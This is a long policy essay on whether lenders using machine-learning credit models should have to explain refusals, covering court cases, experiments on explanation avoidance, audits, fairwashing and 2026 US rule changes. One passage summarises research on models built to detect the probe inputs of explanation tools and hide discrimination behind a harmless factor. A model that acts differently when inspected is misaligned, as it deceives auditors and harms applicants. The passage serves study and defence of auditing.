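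Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, used a formula to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After many budgets fell, the state called the formula a trade secret and disclosed it only when a court ordered it to. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, represented the roughly 4,000 people affected. He said in a 2017 interview with that organisation that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records before deriving the formula, because they contained data-entry errors or made no sense. He also said the state's own tests had found differences between regions that it could not explain. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary budgets and violated due process, and a settlement later required the state to develop a new one.

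These cases support disclosure more clearly than they support simple models. Idaho's formula was simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet, and in both places the obstacle was the refusal to show the calculation. A letter listing principal reasons would not have helped much either. A disabled person in Idaho might have learned from it which of their assessed needs lowered the budget, but not that the state had thrown out most of its data. Lawyers and statisticians discovered that while representing thousands of people at once. Dana could not bring the same claim, because the Due Process Clause does not bind a private bank.

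### Why accuracy on average does not answer the person refused

Suppose a lender replaces an explainable model with a more accurate one that it cannot explain, and now refuses 500 people a year who would have repaid, down from 600. Critics of mandates point to the 100 people who are better off. Defenders point to the other 500, who gained nothing and can no longer find out why the lender refused them. Vredenburgh's test requires an arrangement to be justifiable to each person it affects, so a benefit to some applicants does not by itself answer the complaint of others.

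The comparison also counts errors before anyone has had a chance to object. If reasons helped one in five of the 600 get the refusal reversed, the explainable model would be left with 480 wrongful refusals, fewer than its rival. The break-even point of one in six may be hard to reach, because many such refusals involve no mistake an applicant could point to. Dana has a 21% chance of default, so she would probably have repaid, yet every figure in her file may be correct. Challenges work best for people whose files are wrong or leave out something important.

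Good average accuracy can also hide a dangerous error. Selbst and Barocas describe a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The association was real, because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, went to hospital earlier and got faster treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them the lowest priority. Testing the model on more of the same records would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who could read the rule would have noticed it immediately.

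Accuracy still matters to individuals, because someone who is rejected by the simple model but would be accepted by the complex one has a complaint as personal as Dana's. Vredenburgh accepts that ruling out complex procedures everywhere would sacrifice too much, partly because accurate algorithms can help distribute benefits fairly. She would let institutions use a complex model and explain it through simpler, high-level rules, with free experts to help people understand and use them. FinRegLab considers such simplified explanations too inaccurate for credit notices.

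Vredenburgh's fallback is to tolerate less opacity as the stakes rise. Where a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. Where it distributes other benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations. She describes US law as treating credit as an entitlement, which would put lending under the stricter test. At that point her argument does restrict which models a lender may use, and the critics' question about the cost returns. (Other defenders deny that there is a cost, on the ground that accurate models need not be opaque.)

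### When decision-makers prefer not to know

Without a legal duty, organisations may not produce explanations, even if these are as useful as defenders say. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan which suggests that people with money at stake may avoid explanations. Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers and showed them pairs of real $10,000 loan requests from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation on which loan to fund, or override it and approve both.

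Some participants earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned $1 if the loan was repaid. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see explanations of them, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Those paid on repayment were more likely to choose the ratings but less likely to choose the explanations. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, puts the increase in avoidance of explanations at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies that the share avoiding them rose from about 45% to about 54%.

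Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, interprets this as wilful ignorance. A check that Chan had planned in advance supports that reading. In the plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) proposed showing some participants whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even, in place of race and gender. With these arbitrary details, the gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished, so participants had little objection to extra information as such.

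They also had a reason to avoid the explanations, because seeing them changed decisions. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, an increase from roughly 18% to 26%. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) similarly found that participants in a parole exercise behaved more fairly on several measures when they saw explanations that highlighted racial bias in an AI's recommendations, although the researchers could not say why.

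A second experiment by Chan found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness is not at issue. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more useful, because it would show whether the AI had treated a harmless gap as a sign of risk. Yet the amount participants would pay for an explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

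These results weaken the case for leaving explanations up to lenders, especially where an explanation might reveal discrimination, but they do not show that an adverse-action notice is the remedy. Participants decided whether to read an explanation, whereas a loan officer can send a notice without reading it. Participants were also not necessarily professionals, and their bonuses were tiny. The explanations that changed decisions stated outright that race and gender had counted. A US lender's model is more likely to pick up race and gender through variables such as postcode, which do not look discriminatory in a list of reasons. The experiment fits better with a duty to show explanations to someone who does not profit from the loan and knows what to look for, such as an auditor.

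### Human decision-makers are opaque too

In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen defend a "symmetry thesis", on which people are owed an explanation whenever a decision they do not understand seriously affects their ability to direct their own lives, whether a person or a machine made it. On this view, machines do not create a special right to explanation. It can seem unfair to demand more of a model than of a loan officer, since nobody can inspect the officer's brain, and the officer may give a rejected applicant a reason that played no part in the decision.

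Vredenburgh's argument has the same scope. Josef K. faced a bureaucracy, and she thinks the right to an explanation applies to any institution that has power over people and that they cannot avoid. The institution owes them an account of its rules and why they apply, which does not require access to anyone's private thoughts. US credit law already treats loan officers and models alike. The comparison with human decision-makers is therefore a stronger objection to rules that cover only automated decisions, as parts of the GDPR do, than to explanation itself.

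A model is easier to hold to account than an officer in one respect, because an examiner can change one entry in Dana's file and run the model again to see whether the score changes. The examiner cannot make an officer decide again with no memory of the first decision. A model's mistakes can also affect more people than one officer's prejudice, because a bank may apply the same model to every applicant.

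Having an employee explain a model's decision does not by itself let people challenge it. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions* describes a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025, where an AI system decided loan applications. Loan officers had to justify its refusals to customers using a few bullet points it supplied, but they could not override it, whatever a customer said in reply.

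### Contesting a decision without explaining the model

That bank offered explanation without contestability, which is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision, correct its inputs and have it changed. Some critics think that contestability is what matters and that people could have it without any explanation of the model. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues stress that contesting a decision means assessing it, which takes more than an explanation. The philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg go further, arguing that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a notice of their article from the research group MINT.

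Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge automated decisions, modelled on due process. They note that US proposals had concentrated on regulating whole systems and had mostly ignored the individual. One of the existing schemes they study is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders dispute a charge. The card company must then investigate and either correct the bill or say why it thinks the charge is right. Nobody has to explain a model, and the scheme can work because the cardholder already knows that she did not buy the item.

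Dana does not have that advantage, since she cannot tell which fact to dispute until the bank tells her which ones affected its decision. Kaminski and Urban accept that meaningful challenges are impossible without adequate notice and transparency. Vredenburgh argues that an appeals process is useless to people who do not know whether to appeal, and that an explanation cannot overturn a decision where there is no appeal. US credit law gives Dana reasons and lets her dispute errors with the credit reporting agency, but it gives her no appeal that would oblige the bank to reconsider. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

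How much the bank must explain depends on what Dana wants to say in reply.

| Dana's complaint | What she needs |
|---|---|
| The bank used the wrong card limit | The factor and the figure the bank used |
| Her file leaves out a recent repayment | The factor, and a reviewer who can change the decision |
| A short history is a poor reason to refuse her | The bank's grounds for thinking that it predicts default |
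| The model disadvantages women | Results for many applicants, compared by sex |

She can make all of these complaints without following a thousand decision trees. A slightly fuller adverse-action notice and a right of review would be enough for the first two. The third calls for a justification. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that EU credit law should require one alongside any technical explanation.

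Sometimes people need to know only the general rule to challenge a decision. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian government system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months, and claimed benefits only during the other six, would appear to have earned $500 a fortnight all year and could receive a false debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

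No explanation of Dana's own refusal, however, could establish the complaint about women. She could learn every factor that lowered her score and still not know how the bank treats men with similar records. Vredenburgh notes that US employment law deals with this problem by relying on statistical patterns across many decisions and requires the employer to justify its practice once a troubling pattern appears.

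## The case for checking what models do instead of requiring explanations

Some scholars would protect people like Dana mainly with statistics on many decisions. They think critics and defenders of explanation mandates both focus on the wrong thing, because what matters about a high-stakes model is how it treats people, and a regulator can test that directly. They would have the regulator measure outcomes, or audit the few features of a model most likely to cause harm, and otherwise let lenders make their models as complex as they like.

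### The example of medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues for this approach in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled account of why it works. Some treatments based on convincing theories have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that hospitals should judge a diagnostic model as they judge a drug, by whether it has been shown to work reliably for the specific task. Requiring explanations could harm patients if it made diagnoses less accurate.

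The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a hard case for this view. It predicted deaths well under existing care, but London's standard would require a separate test of using it to decide whom to treat first. That test might have delayed treatment for some asthma patients, whereas a doctor who read the model's rule could have caught the error beforehand.

Validation is even harder in lending. A drug trial records what happened to the patients who did not get the drug, but a bank never learns whether Dana would have repaid the loan it refused her, so its records cannot show how many of its refusals were mistakes. A lender's interests may also differ from those of its applicants or its regulator, whereas a doctor generally wants what the patient wants, so a model can be accurate enough for the lender and still do something the regulator would stop if she knew about it.

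Babic and Cohen argue that a post-hoc explanation deserves a place in the law only if it helps people act and plan, reveals the actual reasons for the decision, and gives them grounds for judgements such as blame. They argue that even a plausible explanation often does none of these things. They call this a "bait and switch" in their title because people are promised an understanding of the decision but get a rationalisation.

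This criticism is most convincing when the explanation describes a simple imitation of the model, and less convincing for counterfactual explanations. If the bank reruns its model with Dana's card use at 60% of her limits and her score rises to 680, she learns a fact about the model that she can act on.

### Explanations that make a model look fair

A lender that can choose its explanation can pick a flattering one. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues used a program to search for simple sets of rules that closely imitated an unfair black-box model but looked fairer than the model.

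An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still hide a disparity between groups. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 majority applicants and 40 of 100 minority applicants. A simple rule makes the same decisions, except that it refuses ten of the majority applicants the model approved and approves ten of the minority applicants the model refused. The rule approves 50 people in each group. It matches the model in 180 of 200 cases, so the lender could present it as a 90% faithful explanation, but it would hide the model's 20-point gap in approval rates.

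*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that models can be built to deceive attribution tools. These tools feed a model altered copies of a real record and measure how the output changes. Many of the copies don't resemble any real person's record, so a second program can learn to recognise them. The researchers built models that decided by race or sex when a record looked real and by a harmless factor when it looked artificial. The tools often reported the harmless factor as the main one.

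A count of approvals by group would have exposed both tricks, because it depends on what the model did to real applicants. A lender could also try to game the count by making its model behave well on the records it expects an examiner to use, but that is difficult if the examiner draws the records from actual applications.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

Counting approvals can reveal a gap, but it doesn't show how to close it or how much accuracy would be lost by doing so. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess study the problem as a game between a lender and a regulator in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021, revised 2024).

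The lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment. The regulator also cares about something else, such as the difference between groups. She cannot follow a model made of thousands of trees, but she can get a summary of it, in the form of a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. She moves first and decides what the coefficients in the summary must be. The lender then picks the model it likes best among those whose summary complies. Blattner and colleagues show that it will choose

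x_A β* + r(x)

where x_A stands for the variables in the summary, β* for the coefficients the regulator demands, and r(x) for everything in the lender's preferred model that the summary leaves out. In other words, the lender obeys on the part she can see and pleases itself on the rest.

She could instead allow only linear formulas with a few variables. She could then see the whole formula and dictate every number in it, but she would lose whatever the missing variables and their interactions would have contributed.

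Consider four kinds of borrower, all equally common, whose true chances of repaying the lender predicts correctly.

| Borrower | Lender's prediction | Regulator's ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Light card use, long history | 90% | 85% |
| Light card use, short history | 90% | 95% |
| Heavy card use, long history | 80% | 75% |
| Heavy card use, short history | 60% | 65% |

The regulator wants to raise scores for short histories because minority applicants are more likely to have them. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of people with long histories and 70% of people with short ones, or 80% overall. If the regulator attaches a cost λ to the difference between the groups' average scores, her ideal score is

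f*(x) = f(x) − λ [g(x) − ḡ] / [2ḡ(1 − ḡ)]

where f(x) is the accurate prediction, g(x) is the majority's share of people with features x, and ḡ is its share of everyone. With λ at 0.16, the formula moves each score by the five points in the table.

If she allows only one variable, her best formula gives light card users 90% and heavy users 70%. Every score is then five points from her ideal. She does no better if she allows the complex model and asks for a summary by card use. The lender's predictions already average 90% for light users and 70% for heavy users, as her ideal scores do, so the lender passes without changing anything.

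A summary by length of history works much better. She sees an average of 85% for long histories and 75% for short ones, and can require 80% for both. The lender loses the least accuracy by taking five points from everyone with a long history and giving five to everyone with a short one, which produces exactly the scores she wanted.

The main theorem generalises the example. When the two parties want different scores for the same applicants, the regulator does better with a complex model and a summary than with a simple model if and only if

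min_β ∫ [f(x) − f*(x) − x_A β]² dμ(x) < min_β ∫ [f*(x) − x_S β]² dμ(x)

where x_S stands for the variables in the simple model and μ for the mix of applicants. The left side measures how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator escapes the summary. The right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal model a simple formula fails to reproduce. In the example the right side is 0.05², or 0.0025. The left side is also 0.0025 with a summary by card use, but zero with a summary by history.

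Complex models therefore work better when the gap between the two parties' aims is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. Simple models work better when the disagreement is large and complicated, or when a few variables capture nearly everything the regulator wants. If the parties agree about every applicant's risk and disagree only about which applicants matter most, a model that predicts well for everyone suits them both without an audit, while a simple model has to give up accuracy for some applicants to gain it for others. These conclusions assume that the regulator knows how features and repayment are distributed among applicants, and they leave out errors caused by limited data.

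### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tried the idea on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. To predict whether each person would default within two years, they built a complex model from boosted trees that used all 518 available variables and a simple linear model that used five. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, which put about 20% of the sample in a minority group. They counted anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85% as approved.

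They compared two summaries, each with five variables. The general summary used the five variables that best predicted repayment, mainly signs of past trouble with debt. The targeted summary used the five that best distinguished majority from minority borrowers, which had more to do with access to credit and how people used it, such as a person's average credit card limit.

The regulator could then change the weight the model gave each variable. Under the general summary, for example, she reduced the weight on the share of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent. A borrower whose share was ten percentage points higher than another's would have a predicted default rate 1.1 points lower than the lender's weight implied.

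| Model | Majority's advantage in approval rate (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted summary closed the gap and still left the model more accurate than either simple one. (The paper's introduction gives 1.0 point as the amount by which a simple model reduced the gap, but the results table shows it as the gap that remained.)

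The first row is bad news for anyone who expects complexity alone to help minorities. Without a constraint, the complex model favoured majority applicants by two and a half times as much as the lender's simple model did. A government that relaxed its demand for simple models and put no audit in its place would, on these figures, have got better predictions and a wider approval gap. (A smaller gap does not mean that more creditworthy minority applicants got cards, which is a separate question about who loses from simplification.)

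The constraint also reduced accuracy more than the paper's phrase "only a small cost in predictive power" suggests. It raised the squared error by about 10%, to 0.1031, the same error the researchers got from a formula that used only a commercial credit score. Some of that increase was deliberate, since the regulator wanted scores that differed from the most accurate predictions. The model may also still have ranked people well within each group.

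The test is also weak evidence against interpretable models in general, because the simple model used so few variables. A linear formula that used all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, so about 85% of the complex model's advantage over the lender's five-variable formula came from having more variables. The researchers found a similar pattern with ten and twenty variables, still far fewer than 518. A bank could find principal reasons in the 518-variable formula much as it did in Dana's scorecard, though the weights on hundreds of overlapping variables would be hard to interpret.

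In a second test, the regulator wanted a model that predicted well in a recession, while the lender gave recessions only 20% of the weight in its calculations. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications had failed and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none otherwise. In the recession, the unconstrained complex model had an error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's simple model. With the targeted summary, the complex model's error fell to 0.156.

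Blattner and colleagues describe the constrained complex model as better for both the lender and the regulator in this test too. For the lender, it is better than the simple model the regulator would impose, but worse than a simple model the lender chose itself. On the lender's own weighting, the average error would be about 0.131 with the constrained model, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with the lender's.

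It is also unclear how far these results would apply to a real agency. Everyone in the main sample had already obtained a card, so the test provides little evidence about borrowers with little credit history. The researchers set the coefficients by first building the regulator's ideal model from the same 518 variables. An agency would need the lender's data and staff who could do the same.

The timing of a check matters too. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules that apply before a model is trained, after training but before use, and during use. They see a particular opportunity in the middle stage, because rules set before training tend to be rigid and rules based on results tend to be blunt. In the earlier paper, Blattner and colleagues argue that later losses may result from bad luck as easily as from bad choices, so a lender that expects to be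 punished for them may become too cautious.

### Lenders already test outcomes

US lenders have been checking their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. Staff commonly begin by rating a model's risk, which is higher the more directly the model affects consumers. They then review its variables, often with green, yellow and red lists, to remove any that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Models used to decide who gets a loan, and at what price, also go through a disparate impact test.

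Black and colleagues found that methods varied widely beyond that common core. They also found that supervision kept the work going, because examiners visit a bank and inspect its practices whether or not anyone has complained. Employment law has almost no such supervision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission acts mainly on individual complaints, which is why Kyle Behm's case depended on one from his father.

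Proposals to replace explanations with audits need an agency with the power to inspect companies, and Black and colleagues report that recent bills on algorithmic discrimination almost never give an agency that power. Even in lending, the legal duties apply to institutions that provide credit but not to vendors of credit scores.

### What an audit leaves the applicant

None of this helps Dana if the bank has recorded the wrong limit on one of her cards, because an audit of group averages would not detect the mistake. A bank with equal approval rates across groups would also pass the audit, even if it had turned down hundreds of people in each group who would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues analyse a game with a lender and a regulator but no applicant, so an explanation in it has value only for what the regulator learns from it.

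Their result is an argument against requiring fully transparent models, but neither US credit law nor the GDPR requires them. A bank can send Dana the reasons for its decision and also have its model audited, which is roughly what large US banks have been doing. The case for audits becomes a case against notices only if notices push lenders towards simpler models or give reasons too inaccurate to be worth sending, and both are empirical questions.

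Audits also need a legal standard. An examiner who finds a gap of 4.5 points has to know whether the law allows it and how strong the lender's justification must be. Explanations depend less on such a standard, because a bank can tell Dana why it refused her even if no one has settled what a fair approval rate would be.

### The standard that federal credit law lost in 2026

Disparate impact was the standard for credit for nearly fifty years. It entered Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), in 1977 as the "effects test", and the CFPB removed it in a rule of April 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article for lawyers who represent borrowers, places the change within a wider federal campaign that followed an executive order of April 2025. The CFPB justified the change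 by saying that the regulation had to match the wording of the Act.

The rule did not change the requirements for adverse-action notices. Federal credit law kept the duty to explain but, as the CFPB reads it, dropped the standard for outcomes, the reverse of what advocates of audits recommend. The duty to explain was also better protected, because Congress wrote it into ECOA itself, while the effects test rested on a regulation and on how courts and agencies had read the Act.

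The new rule may even make it risky for a lender to act on a targeted audit. It still treats a neutral criterion as discrimination if the criterion serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic. The targeted summary picks out the variables that best reveal minority status and changes their weight to narrow the gap between groups, which an opponent could call applying a proxy with the intention of advantaging someone. For-profit lenders can also no longer run special credit programmes for groups defined by race, colour, national origin or sex, which ECOA's rules used to permit under certain conditions.

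Courts can reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently found that ECOA prohibits disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has since told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of statutes. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim, but she now has to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong. She is also less likely to get help from a federal examiner, and the people who do the testing said examiners were the main reason it got done. Those interviews took place before the rule was final, so they cannot show whether lenders have cut back on testing.

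Other laws offer some protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and NCLC argues that this remains true even though the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on the subject. The Act applies to mortgages, other loans secured on a home, and loans for repairing or improving one. Dana's $10,000 loan would qualify if she wanted it for a new roof but not for a car. Unlike ECOA, the Act does not list age as a protected characteristic, and a rule about length of credit history is especially likely to count against young people.

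For cards, car loans and most personal loans, borrowers have to rely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law in May 2026. Elsewhere, protection may depend on state regulations or court decisions, so two lenders could use the same model on similar applicants and face different duties.

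Two lawsuits seek to restore the federal standard. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comment and answered the comments inadequately, and that the bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations are the plaintiffs in the October suit, which Rouzer announced and which is before a federal court in Massachusetts. They also challenge the rule's limits on special credit programmes and its weaker ban on discouraging people from applying. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that the legal battle was still under way.

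## Whether explanation duties have led lenders to choose simpler models

Critics of explanation duties start from the claim that a lender that must explain its refusals picks a simpler model than it otherwise would. FinRegLab discussed model design with Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony for its April 2026 framework. The framework describes lenders' practices without counting the lenders that follow them, so it can show that some lenders simplify their models in order to explain decisions, but not how many.

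The framework probably also understates how often the duty deters lenders, because it reflects the experience of large banks that already build machine-learning models in house. A bank that had given up on machine learning because of the notice rules would have had little to contribute to the framework.

### What large banks say about model design

US banks started using machine learning to detect fraud decades ago but have been slower to use it to decide who gets a loan. FinRegLab attributes the delay to a mix of regulatory and technical considerations. Adapting adverse-action notices is one of several compliance tasks that can strongly affect when and how a bank adopts machine learning, but FinRegLab does not separate its effect from those of the other tasks.

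Some lenders that have adopted machine learning severely limit the complexity of their models as a matter of policy, to make them easier to explain. Others try different limits during development and measure how much each one reduces accuracy. The first group behaves much as critics of explanation duties say lenders do, since a blanket policy can rule out a complex model before anyone has checked how much accuracy it would add.

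The number of variables in lenders' models ranges from dozens to thousands. Banks prefer fewer, partly because a model with too many can fit chance patterns in its training data (overfitting). Extra variables also make a model harder to interpret and more expensive to run, because staff have to monitor the quality of each one. Developers often stop adding variables when another would barely improve the AUC, a measure of how well the model separates borrowers who default from those who repay.

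Nonbank lenders are more likely than banks to use thousands of variables, even though they owe applicants the same notices, so the notice duty alone cannot explain why banks use fewer. Guidance on model risk, which applies only to banks, is an obvious possible explanation. But examiners also watch banks more closely, which could make the same notice duty affect banks more.

### When the letter changes the model

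Explanation notices most clearly affect model design through monotonicity constraints, which allow a model's estimate to move in only one direction as a variable rises. For example, a lender might require that heavier card use never lower a borrower's estimated risk.

| Share of card limits in use | Borrowers | Actual default rate | Best estimate under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 200 | 8% | 5% |
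| 10% to 50% | 600 | 4% | 5% |
| Over 50% | 200 | 15% | 15% |

In this example, people who hardly use their cards are riskier than moderate users. The constraint prevents the model from reflecting that, so at best it can give both groups their combined average risk of 5%. In return, the lender can give "card use too high" as the reason whenever card use counts against someone. Without the constraint, that reason would be false for an applicant who lost points for using too little credit.

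FinRegLab reports that some lenders impose constraints for this purpose. US law does not require a notice to state a direction, so these lenders are simplifying their models to send a more helpful letter than the law requires. The constraint also does not make a model interpretable, since a thousand boosted trees can all satisfy it and still be impossible to follow. A lender can keep the lost detail by using one variable for very light use and another for heavy use, each with its own reason.

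Some lenders also avoid compound variables, such as the ratio of debt to income, to keep their notices simple. The applicant then learns whether debt or income was the problem. Boosted trees may lose little accuracy from this, because they can learn how debt and income interact.

A bank can also restrict what a complex model decides. In a "second look" system, a traditional model makes the first decision and a machine-learning model reviews only the applicants it refused. Many lenders then take the reasons for a final refusal from the traditional model alone, so they do not have to explain the complex one. But the better model cannot catch bad risks that the traditional model approved, and lenders generally do not use the better model to set interest rates. FinRegLab describes these systems mainly as cautious pilots that limit complaints and unexpected harm, so avoiding explanations is at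 most part of the motive.

Other banks have responded to the duty by spending more on explanation. After agencies issued guidance on notices, some built automated systems to check whether their explanation tools were accurate for each model. The critics predict the opposite response, though this one is open mainly to banks that can afford it.

### The claim that lenders simplify defensively

In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, a policy letter from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) write that firms "rationally pursue defensive strategies" when disclosure duties are unpredictable and trade secret protection varies between jurisdictions. They say firms simplify their models to limit what they must explain, restrict certain techniques, and narrow their lending criteria to avoid disputed cases. They warn that this can lead to mispriced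 loans and fewer borrowers.

The letter gives no data on lenders' models, no example of a lender that has done this and no source for the claim. It presents the core ideas of a longer study by the same four researchers. The claim seems to be a deduction from firms' incentives, which is plausible but shows only that firms would have a reason to simplify.

Explaining a complex model often means comparing the applicant with past borrowers, whose records are personal data. European data-protection law restricts the use of such data for new purposes, so a lender may have to explain a decision without knowing whether it can legally use the data the explanation needs. Scorecards mostly avoid this problem because explaining them requires at most a few averages.

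If lenders choose simpler models largely because they are unsure what the law requires, a clearer duty might reduce this caution without giving applicants less explanation. Bauer and colleagues propose that accredited intermediaries produce standard reports on a lender's model, one for consumers and one for supervisors. In the United States, according to FinRegLab, some lenders have asked the CFPB for a longer list of sample reasons for adverse decisions, while others fear that standard wording would discourage them from using new kinds of data.

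### What surveys of lenders can tell

For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms, including 50 UK banks. Gradient boosting, the method behind boosted trees, accounted for 32% of all uses of AI, more than three times the share of the next most common type. Of the firms using AI, 81% applied some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values. UK firms are subject to data-protection rules derived from the GDPR, so these rules have not kept complex models out of finance.

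Explanation duties may still have kept complex models out of lending. Retail banking accounted for only 11% of uses, and many of the rest, such as detecting cyberattacks, seldom require a letter explaining a decision to a customer.

The regulators also asked firms how much various things constrained their use of AI.

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |
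| FCA's Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% |
| Too little talent or access to skills | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Safety, security and robustness of models | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |

Nearly four in five firms called explainability a constraint of some size, though the constraint they most often called large was a lack of skills. The regulators grouped explainability with the non-regulatory constraints, so firms may have been thinking of their customers or engineers and not of the law. Data protection covers the duty to explain along with much else, such as keeping data secure. The answers also do not show whether a firm had chosen a simpler model as a result. The figures are two years old, and the regulators have since run a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

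In an FT Longitude survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 63% were willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one (Gibson, 2026, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*). EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), which dates the survey to June and July 2026, describes the same answer as a willingness to "consider" less transparent AI, which is a weaker commitment. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the research.

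Defenders of explanation duties can cite the 63% as evidence that the duties have not led bankers to prefer simple models. Critics can reply that if so many bankers would like a black-box model, something must be stopping those who do not have one. Neither press account reports what bankers think might be stopping them.

### Other pressures towards simpler models

A bank that did not have to send a single letter would still have reasons to keep its models simple.

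| Pressure | Who feels it most | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer notices | All US creditors | Constraints on direction, fewer compound variables |
| Model-risk guidance | Large banks | Developers must justify complexity |
| Fair-lending law | All US creditors | Fewer variables that could stand in for race or sex |
| Overfitting | Lenders with few past loans | Fewer variables, shallower trees |
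| Staff and running costs | Small lenders | Fewer variables, or a model bought from a vendor |

Model risk may influence a large bank's choice of model more than the duty to explain decisions does. FinRegLab reports that a bank's independent reviewers often ask whether a model has more variables than it needs, and some banks require developers to build a traditional model for comparison. Developers generally propose the complex model only if it predicts better, and banks differ in how much better it has to be. The reviewers ask about extra variables to protect the bank from losses, and would do so even if applicants had no right to reasons.

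The two duties can also add to each other's cost. If staff preparing the notices find a problem that requires changing the model, the change can trigger another review.

Fair-lending law gives lenders reasons to choose simpler models and reasons to use machine learning. Removing variables that stand in for race or sex makes models smaller, but machine learning lets a lender quickly generate many alternative models and look for one that is both accurate and fairer, which is harder to do by hand. FinRegLab left most of this subject out of the framework because federal regulators were changing the rules.

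### How supervision changed in April 2026

FinRegLab published its framework just before the supervisory duty changed. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the model-risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. They also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

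The new guidance, SR 26-2, is less demanding of banks. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". For the large banks it mainly concerns, they tied the amount of checking to how much the bank relies on a model and for what purpose. They also accepted that studying the theory behind a model may be less practical than measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models. That should help lenders that use boosted trees, which have no simple theory to study.

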